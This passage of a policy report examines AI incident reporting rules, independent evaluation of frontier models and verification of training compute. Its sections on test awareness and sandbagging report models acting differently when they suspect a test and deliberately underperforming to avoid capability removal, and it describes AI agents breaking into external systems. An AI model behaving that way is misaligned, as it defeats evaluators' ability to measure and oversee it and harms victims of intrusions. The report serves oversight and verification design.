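OpenAI has complained that the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behavior, PYMNTS reports. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, has developed the closest thing to a common vocabulary. It distinguishes an "AI incident", which has caused harm, from an "AI hazard", which plausibly could. Its 2025 common reporting framework adds 29 criteria for describing an incident, such as its date, the harm and the system involved. Reporting under the framework is voluntary and has no deadline. The framework could still become the basis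 of a shared form, although China is not an OECD member. In draft guidance on high-risk AI systems, the European Commission (2025) seeks to align the Act's incident monitoring with the framework wherever possible.

At the UN Security Council on 23 September, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic made similar requests there. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted accurate and rapid systems for reporting and classifying incidents. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents "significant to global security", a threshold that might well exclude the Australian case.

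The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly all states, avoid relying on a single threshold. A government that learns of an unusual outbreak asks four questions:

1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, it must notify the World Health Organization (WHO). A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notice. An AI version could keep the first three questions and replace the fourth with one about whether the model got around its developer's controls. The Hugging Face attack would clearly qualify. The Australian break-in would also qualify, despite the minor harm, because it was unexpected and crossed a border. The drawback would be more reports, many of them about trivial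 events.

### The first notice

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate, "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for these reports, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them. Developers don't have to sign the Code, but the Commission accepts it as a way to demonstrate compliance.

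| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline for the first notice |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developer to AI Office | 2 days: serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| | | 5 days: serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights |
| | | 10 days: death |
| | | 15 days: serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights |
| California, SB 53 | Developer to Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
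| | Developer to a suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developer to the state | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| OECD framework | Voluntary | None |
| Nuclear notification convention | State to affected states and the IAEA | "Forthwith" |
| International Health Regulations | State to WHO | 24 hours after assessing the event |

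The European deadlines apply even when a developer's information is incomplete. The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the developer's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The developer notes anything it doesn't yet know. The Commission published a template with matching fields on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). California requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the law's text as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database.

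Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July, so if the EU's five-day deadline applied, it expired on 29 July. Anthropic disclosed them publicly on 30 July. If it told the European Commission first, as the Commission official said, the notice was on time or at most a day late. In the Australian case, OpenAI would have missed every deadline in the table. It wrote to Services Australia at least 29 days after recording the incident, nearly twice the longest European limit.

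Fear of liability gives developers a reason to delay reporting an incident, or to decide that it doesn't qualify. The Commission therefore states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the law firm act legal leaves open whether this will hold in practice. The Australian government responded to OpenAI's notice by setting up a taskforce to investigate, among other things, whether the break-in was illegal. That is a reasonable response, but it could make other companies more reluctant to report.

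States also fear the consequences of reporting. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus to WHO on 24 November 2021, soon after its scientists identified it. Within two days Britain, the EU and the United States had moved to restrict travel from southern Africa. A state that expects an AI incident report to lead to export controls or a ban on its companies' models will hesitate to file one. One remedy is to punish late or missing reports more heavily than the incidents themselves, so that states risk more by staying silent than by reporting.

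A notice can also fail at the receiving end. OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 a.m. Australian time to a Services Australia address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, and confirmed the vulnerability the following Tuesday. The Prime Minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

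Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states concluded five months after Chernobyl, each party and the IAEA name a contact point that is available around the clock. The International Health Regulations require similar national contact points. A list of contact points for AI would be cheap, and states could set it up before agreeing on what counts as a serious incident.

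### Updates

Under the EU's Code, the developer updates its report every four weeks until the incident is resolved. It then has 60 days to file a final report with a root cause analysis, which covers the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. The Code sets no deadline for resolving the incident, so the final report on a complicated case could take a long time. California law allows a developer to amend its first report when it learns more but doesn't require it to.

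Authorities also need a way to ask for information that the developer would rather withhold. OpenAI invited the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to examine the Hugging Face attack, but it limited their review to at most 18 days of events, although it had detected irregular activity as early as May. The researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Mission Local quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode AI, as saying the review left open what OpenAI knew and when. An authority with the power to demand records would not have had to accept those terms.

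The health regulations require states to keep supplying detailed information after the first notice, including laboratory results. This written duty does not always ensure that states share information promptly. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the new coronavirus by 2 January 2020, but the sequence became public only around 11 January, which delayed the development of tests elsewhere.

### Warning other states

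The European and American rules require incident reports only to authorities at home. The AI Office can share information with EU member states, and California's emergency office can pass reports to the federal government, but neither has a legal duty to warn a foreign country. OpenAI wrote directly to the Australian agency, and no treaty obliged the US government to inform Australia's.

The nuclear convention requires a state where an accident happens to notify the countries that the accident may affect, directly or through the IAEA, and to give its time, place and nature. The IAEA must then pass the information on to the other parties. The state's duty to notify covers accidents at private companies as well as state facilities, and an AI treaty would need the same coverage.

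The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies only if radioactive material crosses, or may cross, a border in amounts that could matter for safety in another state. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, but no country reported a release. A large group of European scientists later traced it to the area of Mayak, a Russian nuclear complex in the southern Urals. Russia denied that Mayak was the source. The levels were too low to endanger health in the rest of Europe, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report even if it had accepted the scientists' finding. The convention gave the IAEA no power to inspect the site.

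WHO has somewhat more power, because it can act on unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them. The government must send at least an initial reply within 24 hours. WHO learned of the outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a public notice by the city's health commission and from an online disease-monitoring service. It asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January. The reply was late, but without the power to ask, WHO would have had to wait for China to volunteer the information. An AI body with the same power could have written to OpenAI's home government as soon as Hugging Face announced that an unidentified agent had attacked it.

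Suppose the United States and Australia had both belonged to a system with the EU's five-day deadline for developers and a 24-hour deadline for governments. OpenAI had recorded the portal incident by 12 August, so it would have had to tell a US authority by 17 August, and that authority would have had to tell Australia's contact point by 18 August, 23 days before OpenAI's email and about a month before the Prime Minister's office heard. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before that, and it would have required a federal reporting law that the United States does not have.

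A state that receives a warning doesn't have to act on it. The nuclear convention leaves protective measures to the states that receive notice, and a developer's recommendations in an EU report don't bind the AI Office. But a country with vulnerable computers has its own reasons to repair them, so the lack of an obligation matters less if the warning contains enough technical detail and reaches someone who can use it.

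### The channel between the United States and China

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China, the two countries with the most capable models, announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House refers to "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text refers to "AI incidents". The difference may be only one of vocabulary, but neither text defines an incident.

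US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the next summit that the United States and China would exchange methods for testing models and set up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that, as of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after an alert.

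The governments had promised another exchange by the end of November. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it mentions neither the channel nor a session of the dialogue. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" without explaining what they are. Officials may have met privately, but as of early December neither government appears to have announced that the dialogue met as planned, or that it has set triggers, staffing or response times.

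If AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power company's network, China might mistake it for an attack by the US government. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that either side could misread a technical event this way without shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Even over a bare channel, a quick message from Washington could help, but only if China had reason to believe it. A record of honest reports about smaller incidents would provide that reason, so there is a case for a low reporting threshold.

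### Publishing the lessons

Most of what the public knows about the 2026 cases comes from the companies, the victims and journalists. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face attack, and METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages of their own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The law did not require either publication. Reports filed with authorities are much less visible. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed one about the German wiki but would not say when, so outsiders can't tell whether it met the deadline. California does not make individual reports public and will publish only anonymized annual summaries, starting in 2027.

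Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, suggested to the Security Council that companies should have to share the full records of what their agents did. Other developers would learn a great deal from these records, but so would anyone looking for a method of attack. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organizations its models had entered. The nuclear industry has a compromise that might suit AI better. Since the early 1980s, national regulators have exchanged detailed reports on unusual events at power plants through a system that the IAEA now runs with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. The regulators restrict access to the full reports so that operators will be frank, and the two agencies publish general lessons every few years.

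## Testing of declared models by outside evaluators

Developers usually report their own test results and have an interest in favorable ones. If an agreement says that a model must stay below some level of ability, or that its safeguards must withstand misuse, someone other than the developer has to check. Governments and private groups already test frontier models before and after release, almost always because the developer agreed to it.

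### From a rule to a finding

The evaluator first restates the rule as a claim that a test could contradict, which can be hard. OpenAI, for example, rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. An evaluator would have to decide what number counts as "many" and what counts as hardened. Because it can't attack real power grids, it would also have to build a realistic network of its own and decide in advance what counts as a breach, for instance taking over the network in one of 20 runs.

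Evaluators need to test the version of a model that fits the rule they are checking, because a result for one version is weak evidence about another. If the rule concerns what the model can do, they need a version with the safeguards switched off, since a criminal may get around the safeguards or steal the weights. Checking a rule about the safeguards themselves requires the version on sale, with every filter running, and skilled people who try to break it.

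Evaluators run each task many times because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. They give the model the tools a capable attacker would have, and they read the logs to find out whether a failure came from the model or from a broken test. Their finding should state which version they tested, with what settings, for how long, and what they were unable to examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that a finding should lapse when the model changes materially. It also says that evaluators, like financial auditors, should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

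Under the example rule that Baker and colleagues use, a developer whose model gets a bad test result can still deploy it on a large scale, but only after reducing the risk and passing further tests.

### How deep the access goes

An evaluator with an ordinary account can send questions through the public interface and read the answers. This costs little money, requires no permission and tests the product people actually use. But the filters stay on, the developer can see the questions, and the evaluator learns nothing about models that aren't on sale. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had no more access than this, according to Brundage and colleagues.

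Evaluators with access to the weights can retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities and inspect the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. If they also have access to internal records, they can read training logs, incident files and the minutes of release decisions, and repeat some of the developer's tests to check whether it reported the results honestly. To prevent theft, they can do this work on company premises or on monitored laptops. Confidential computing could reduce the need to trust the evaluators. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried it on H100 chips, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

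An evaluator stationed inside the company can also watch decisions as they happen. US bank supervisors keep examiners permanently at the largest banks, and a draft bill in Congress would do something similar for AI companies. Permanent presence matters most for internal models. OpenAI says its precautions for GPT-6 Astra include an alignment test that can block a model from internal use. Unlike someone with a customer account, a resident evaluator can tell whether that test took place. Resident evaluators may come to share the outlook of the people they work beside, so an agreement should probably rotate them.

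Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Access and duration | Cost | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Extended interface access and a few documents; weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that are hard to bring out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Some access to model internals, records and staff; at least several months | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
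| 3, high | Full access to weights and records; several years | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised chips |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks, including of hardware, and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They intend the fourth level for treaties between rival states. In January 2026 they judged it infeasible, but thought it might be ready by late 2027 if serious investment began soon. The main obstacle is building monitoring that a hostile state would trust. Cost is a smaller one, since several million dollars a year is less than 1% of the price of the chips for a training run at California's threshold.

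### Who tests frontier models today

The best-known government evaluator is the UK's AI Security Institute, part of the country's science ministry. The UK government says the institute tests leading systems before and after deployment and works with the companies to strengthen safeguards based on its findings. Companies participate voluntarily. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended this arrangement in August but did not rule out a law.

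Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brundage and colleagues credit the two institutes with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. The US system is also voluntary, but it may still influence release dates. According to Forkast, a trade news site, the US government cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for release on 26 June 2026 after early access for safety tests, and the model went public on 9 July. CAISI has also tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It needed no help from the company, because anyone can download the weights.

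China has a looser arrangement. In February 2025 a group of Chinese universities, laboratories and state-linked institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. The association is more a network than a testing agency, although members such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory run their own risk tests. Chinese law requires security assessments for public chatbots, but these deal largely with prohibited content. There are no publicly known cases of pre-release testing of a closed Chinese model by a Western institute, or of a closed American model by a Chinese one.

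The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which took that name in late 2025, has ten member institutes, including the British and American ones but none from China. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found three published joint tests, the most recent in July 2025. The first was a pilot in November 2024, and the second covered languages and cybersecurity in February 2025. The United States did not join the third, which covered AI agents.

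Private evaluators include the nonprofit METR and the companies Apollo Research and Irregular. Developers invite them to test models and summarize their results in "system cards", the reports that come with new models. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for instance, Anthropic says METR's findings are consistent with its own assessment of how far the models speed up AI research. The evaluators' contracts with developers are mostly confidential and vary.

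### A British test of hacking ability

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that is its hardest hacking test so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a series of such networks, which the institute built in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cybersecurity agency. An earlier one imitated a small, weakly defended company, and Claude Mythos Preview first completed it in April. Zero Energy has stronger defenses and no planted way in, so a model has to discover one.

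The institute tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs and that an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

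The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which would happen less than 5% of the time if its true success rate were below 78%. However, nobody was defending the network, and an error in the setup gave the models a head start. The runs also didn't test whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop a customer from doing the same.

OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the published result came too late to influence that decision. The institute considered the result to support OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both Astra models. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience. That response is useful, but a rule that requires testing before deployment needs an evaluator who can make the developer delay release.

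### Is the tested model the deployed one?

A developer keeps many versions of a model, including intermediate copies from training, special editions for large customers, and internal versions with fewer restrictions. It can also alter a product's behavior without changing the weights, by loosening a filter or letting the model use a new tool. An evaluator may therefore examine a well-behaved version while customers or staff use a different one, whether because of carelessness or fraud.

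The main remedy is a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string, often 256 bits long, that a hash function computes from a file of any size. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. The string can't be used to reconstruct the weights, so the developer can safely include it in its declaration. The evaluator computes the fingerprint of the model it tests. Later, the machines that serve customers compute and report the fingerprint of the weights they have loaded, which should match the evaluator's.

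A dishonest developer could report the right string while running different weights, so the report has to come from hardware the developer can't manipulate. MIRI's *Summary* of its work on verification suggests testing under confidential computing and requiring proof that the same code and weights are used during training or deployment. Like the UN Scientific Advisory Board, MIRI doubts that today's chips would withstand an attack by a determined state.

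Any routine update to a model also breaks the fingerprint match, and there is no agreed standard for which changes are big enough to require a new test. An agreement could set one, for example by exempting fine-tuning below a small compute limit. It should also require fingerprints of the filters, the standing instructions and the list of tools, because matching weights do not show whether these have changed.

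Without secure hardware, evaluators can check whether the public product runs the model they tested by asking both the same questions many times and comparing how often each answer comes up. Using ordinary customer accounts makes it harder for the developer to recognize the evaluators and route their questions to a safer model. The comparison would probably expose a crude substitution but miss a small amount of extra training, and evaluators can't use it on a model that the developer uses only internally.

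### Models that recognize a test

Even the right model may behave differently when it is being tested. System cards published in 2026 report that models sometimes remark in their written reasoning that they are probably being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model made these remarks so often that the tests seemed unreliable.

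In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. If the suspicion caused the difference, a test that the model always recognized would understate its rate of unsafe behavior by more than a third. But the model may become suspicious mainly when a hazard is obvious, and obvious hazards are easier to avoid, which could also explain the difference. Suspicion also does not always prevent unsafe behavior. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation where the right answer might be to refuse, and then poured the liquid anyway.

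Forkast reports that Apollo Research found written suspicions of being tested in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. This drop is hard to interpret because the newer model may suspect tests less often, or it may write its suspicions down less often.

A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* (2025) found that GPT-5 sometimes did this when a good result would have led to the removal of its capabilities. A developer that wanted its model to pass could train it to do the same.

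Evaluators can make tests harder for a model to recognize by copying real customer traffic, and they can compare test results with the model's behavior after release. Access to the weights allows stronger methods. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers made a model act more as it would in normal use by altering its internal activity. Briefly retraining a model on the tested task can also bring out an ability it was holding back. Neither method works through a public interface, which is a strong argument against relying on interface tests in a treaty.

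### What a failed attempt proves

One well-documented success shows that a model has an ability. Failure shows only that these evaluators, with their tools and budget, did not bring it out. Suppose a model fails all of $n$ independent runs. At 95% confidence, its true success rate could still be as high as

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 12 runs that all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is 22%, and after 100 it is 3%. At a 3% success rate, an attacker who also made 100 runs would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The bound applies only to runs under the same conditions. Better instructions or a new tool could raise the success rate far above it.

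In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Less than three months later, the model beat Zero Energy in every completed run. The two results don't strictly conflict, since the targets were different and the British setup contained an error. But a government that relied on the September finding would have thought the model less capable than the later result suggested.

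To remedy this, evaluators can work with a version that has no safeguards, retrain it for the task, give it expert-made tools and reward outsiders who get better results from it. States can set the permitted score well below the level they consider dangerous, and let each finding expire after a few months, when better tools may have appeared. MIRI's summary nevertheless concludes that in 2026 capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. States therefore have good grounds to stop a model that fails, but a pass is only weak evidence for permitting one that could be very dangerous.

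### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

Adan and colleagues call an evaluation independent if the evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers. They add that evaluators must be able to run and repeat the tests themselves, and need an institution that lasts beyond one project.

Private evaluators are often not fully independent of the developers they test. The developer chooses them, decides what they see and can decline to invite them again. Being paid by the developer further weakens their independence. Auditing firms in other industries commonly treat a client as a threat to their independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of their fees. To stay below 15%, a firm needs at least seven clients of equal size, and there may not be enough frontier developers to support several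 such firms. Brundage and colleagues therefore want payment models that don't depend on the audited company. A regulator could, for example, fund evaluations through a levy on every developer and assign the evaluators itself.

Evaluators that refuse payment from developers still depend on them for access. METR has declined payment for its evaluations, but in the Hugging Face case it accepted OpenAI's limits on which days and questions it could examine. Government institutes don't depend on developers for money either, but under a voluntary system they still need developers' goodwill to get access.

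A first common standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the result. It would also help if evaluators had a right to publish their verdict, the scope of their work and any restrictions the company imposed. They could still withhold trade secrets and attack methods that work.

### Whether states would accept each other's tests

A government evaluator that is independent of the company may still not satisfy a foreign government, because states have reasons to be lenient with their own leading companies and perhaps to be hard on foreign competitors.

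The international network hasn't solved this problem even among friendly states. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each joint test also ran the models. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the 2025 agent test, but there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises. The automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A country that contributes to a test without running the models can't confirm the result. In May 2026 the British institute agreed with its Australian counterpart to share research findings, which is a smaller commitment than accepting each other's conclusions.

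Mutual recognition would require at least these things:

- The states agree on the claim, the pass mark and how hard evaluators must try to bring out an ability.
- Every result carries a fingerprint of the weights and settings.
- Each state inspects the other's evaluators and can repeat a sample of their tests.
- Each promptly tells the other about failed tests and later changes to the model.

Repeating tests is the hardest of these. Export controls may bar foreign evaluators from seeing the weights, and tests for weapons capabilities contain information that no government wants to hand over. The two sides could instead bring a sealed model and sealed questions to a trusted cluster and receive only the result.

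The Common Criteria agreement, under which some 30 countries accept one another's security certificates for IT products, suggests how far mutual recognition might go. Since 2014 its members have generally accepted certificates only for the two lowest of its seven levels, and China isn't a member. The United States and China could start testing AI with open-weight models. Each side could download the same weights, confirm the fingerprint, run the same tests and compare results without revealing a secret model.

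## Checking that computing power was used as declared

A test shows what a model can do but not how its developer made it. To check that a declared training run happened as described, a verifier can repeat part of it and compare the results. To find undeclared work, the verifier has to estimate how much computing the developer's chips did in total.

### Repeating parts of a training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a procedure that much later research builds on. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) It lets the verifier check a run without seeing the code, the data or the model:

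1. During training, the developer keeps a record of its code and settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and copies of the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints.
2. It gives the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of every item, so it can no longer change the record unnoticed.
3. The verifier picks some segments of the run at random. Each segment goes from one checkpoint to the next.
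4. The developer loads the files for those segments into a trusted cluster with no connection to the outside world. The cluster confirms that the files match the fingerprints, repeats the training from the first checkpoint, and measures how far its result is from the second.
5. The cluster reports whether every difference was within an agreed tolerance.

The same cluster can then check the record against the rule, for example by adding up the compute or testing the finished model. In Shavit's design, software built into the chips would also save fingerprints of the weights at random moments, and the developer would have to produce a matching record for each chip an inspector examined.

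Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, but repeating a sample of segments takes less, especially if the segments are short. In the earlier example of 10,000 chips running for 90 days, saving a checkpoint every hour would produce 2,160 segments. Repeating 300 of them would take 14% of the original compute, and a trusted cluster of 1,000 chips would need about four months. With a checkpoint every minute, repeating 300 segments would take only 0.2% of the original compute, and the same cluster would finish in about two days. But at one terabyte per checkpoint, the developer would have to store about 130,000 terabytes instead of about 2,000. Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%, which favors short segments and a lot of storage.

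### How many segments to check

If a fraction $f$ of the segments are false and the verifier checks $n$ of them, it finds at least one false segment with probability

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If 1% of the segments are false, the probability that 300 checks find at least one of them is $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$. The length of the record hardly affects this probability as long as the record is much longer than the sample. The verifier needs proportionally more checks to detect a smaller false share. Cankaya and colleagues, who apply the formula to records of network traffic, calculate that 3,200 checks would reveal a false share of 0.1% with 96% probability.

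The formula assumes that the developer committed to its record before the verifier chose which segments to check, and that it could not predict or influence the choice. It also assumes that the checks make no errors. If each check recognized a false segment only half the time, the 95% chance of detection would drop to 78%. Checks can also fail honest segments. If 1% of honest segments failed, a verifier who checked 300 segments of an entirely honest record would see three failures on average, so the verifier should investigate a failure before accusing the developer.

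If a developer invents half of its record to cover up another large run, ten random checks will find a false segment 99.9% of the time. Random sampling is much worse at finding a lie concentrated in one place. If a developer joins the records of two different runs and presents them as one, only the segment at the join is false, and checking 300 of the 2,160 segments would find it just 14% of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that need little computation on every segment, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the weights, in addition to more computationally intensive tests on a few.

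### Records that pass without being true

Repeating the declared computation shows that the declared code and data lead to the declared result. It doesn't show that the developer got the result that way, because the developer might have constructed the record backwards from a finished model. In 2021, researchers published proof-of-learning, a first method for proving how a model was trained, and others soon found ways to fool it. Shavit points out that an international verifier has a harder problem. Proof-of-learning was meant to expose someone who had stolen a model and had never seen its real training record. A developer that breaks a treaty has the real record, and it may be willing to use more compute to fake a record than it used for the training run.

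Baker and colleagues describe several defenses, some of which Choi and colleagues tested in 2023. The developer must start from random weights generated from an agreed seed and use the data in a random order that it did not choose. This rules out fakes that depend on a carefully arranged sequence. Models do best on the data they were trained on most recently, so the verifier can also check each checkpoint against the data that the record lists just before it, on which it should do unusually well. To stop the code from inserting precomputed weights, the trusted cluster can require it to measure the error, calculate a small correction and apply it, as a standard training program does, and can run each of these steps separately.

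These defenses make cheating harder but not provably impossible. Baker and colleagues describe the experiments to date as limited, and there is no dependable error rate for a frontier-scale run. The defenses are also less suited to reinforcement learning, where the model often generates its own training data as it goes, so nobody can fix the order of the data in advance. This is a serious gap because frontier developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning. It helps the verifier that the developer must commit to its record before it knows which tests it will face. The verifier can keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

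### Why honest repetitions differ

Even an honest developer can rarely reproduce its own results exactly, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the order of the calculations can change the result. For example, if a machine that keeps seven significant digits adds 1 to 100,000,000, it rounds the sum back to 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. If it subtracts first and then adds 1, it gets 1. An AI chip adds up long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software version and how many users' requests the chip is handling.

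*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the model Qwen-3-235B was sent the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the most likely next token. In training, such differences build up because each update starts from the result of the last one, which is another reason to keep segments short.

The two sides can remove the differences between the original results and the verifier's rerun, or allow for them. To remove them, the developer records the random seeds, the software versions and which requests the chips processed together, and the verifier recreates those conditions on the same type of chip. Software can also make the chips add numbers in a fixed order. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek published such software with its V4 model in April 2026, supposedly with little loss of speed. Baker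 and colleagues suggest running models on whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order. Genuine hardware errors are so rare that the verifier can repeat the calculation when it suspects one.

If the developer and the verifier use different chips or software, the verifier has to allow for some disagreement between their results. It measures how far honest runs differ and sets the tolerance just above that. A wider tolerance reduces false accusations but gives a dishonest developer more room to deviate.

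### Checking what a model was used for

Verifying compliance with rules about deployment requires checking inference, for instance to confirm that a company serves the model that evaluators tested. Inference checks are the best-developed part of the field. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and software uses random numbers to choose among the most likely ones. In the method of Karvonen and colleagues, the provider and the verifier start from the same random seed. The verifier runs its own copy of the model on the prompt and the answer, and checks at each step whether it would have chosen the same token. If the provider is honest, the tokens match more than 98% of the time, and when they don't, there are usually only two or three plausible alternatives.

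The verifier then scores how far the provider's choices depart from its own. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the score could expose a provider that secretly used a cheaper version of a model, with each weight compressed to four bits. Within 300 tokens, a few paragraphs of text, the score separated the compressed version from the real one almost perfectly. (The measure was above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.)

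The provider does no extra computing. The verifier can process a finished answer three to five times as efficiently as the provider generated it, so checking 1% of all answers would take the verifier between 0.2% and 0.33% as much compute as the provider uses for inference. But someone has to store the prompts and answers, and some AI companies let customers choose not to have theirs stored.

Karvonen and colleagues also developed a version that compares numbers from inside the model instead of its words. It needs only two tokens, but the provider has to send extra data with each answer. It also proves less, because a provider could write any text it liked, run the model over it and report the correct internal numbers.

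The published results cover models much smaller than those at the frontier, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method had trouble detecting a slight change in how randomly the provider chose tokens when honest providers might be using either of two types of chip. This would probably not be a problem for a verifier looking for a wholly different model, but it might be for one looking for a subtle change.

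Zero-knowledge proofs are a more rigorous cryptographic alternative. They show mathematically that a computation took place without revealing its contents, but they are still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that would need about 41 days of preparation and proving for a single 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights.

### Accounting for all the work

These checks cover only declared work, but verifiers can use compute accounting to look for undeclared work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting as a register of everything a data center's chips have done. The verifier confirms the entries and then works out whether the chip-hours they leave unaccounted for would be enough for a violation.

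Baker and colleagues give three ways to estimate how much work the register should contain:

- The verifier counts the hours in which the chips were busy and assumes that the declared work ran efficiently. If that work should have taken 60 days and the chips were busy for 90, the developer has 30 days to explain.
- It measures how much electricity the chips used and converts the energy into an estimated number of operations.
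- It records how power use rises and falls, and compares the pattern with what the declared work should produce.

Counting busy hours is the simplest method, but it penalizes honest developers whose software is inefficient. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help these developers improve their software.

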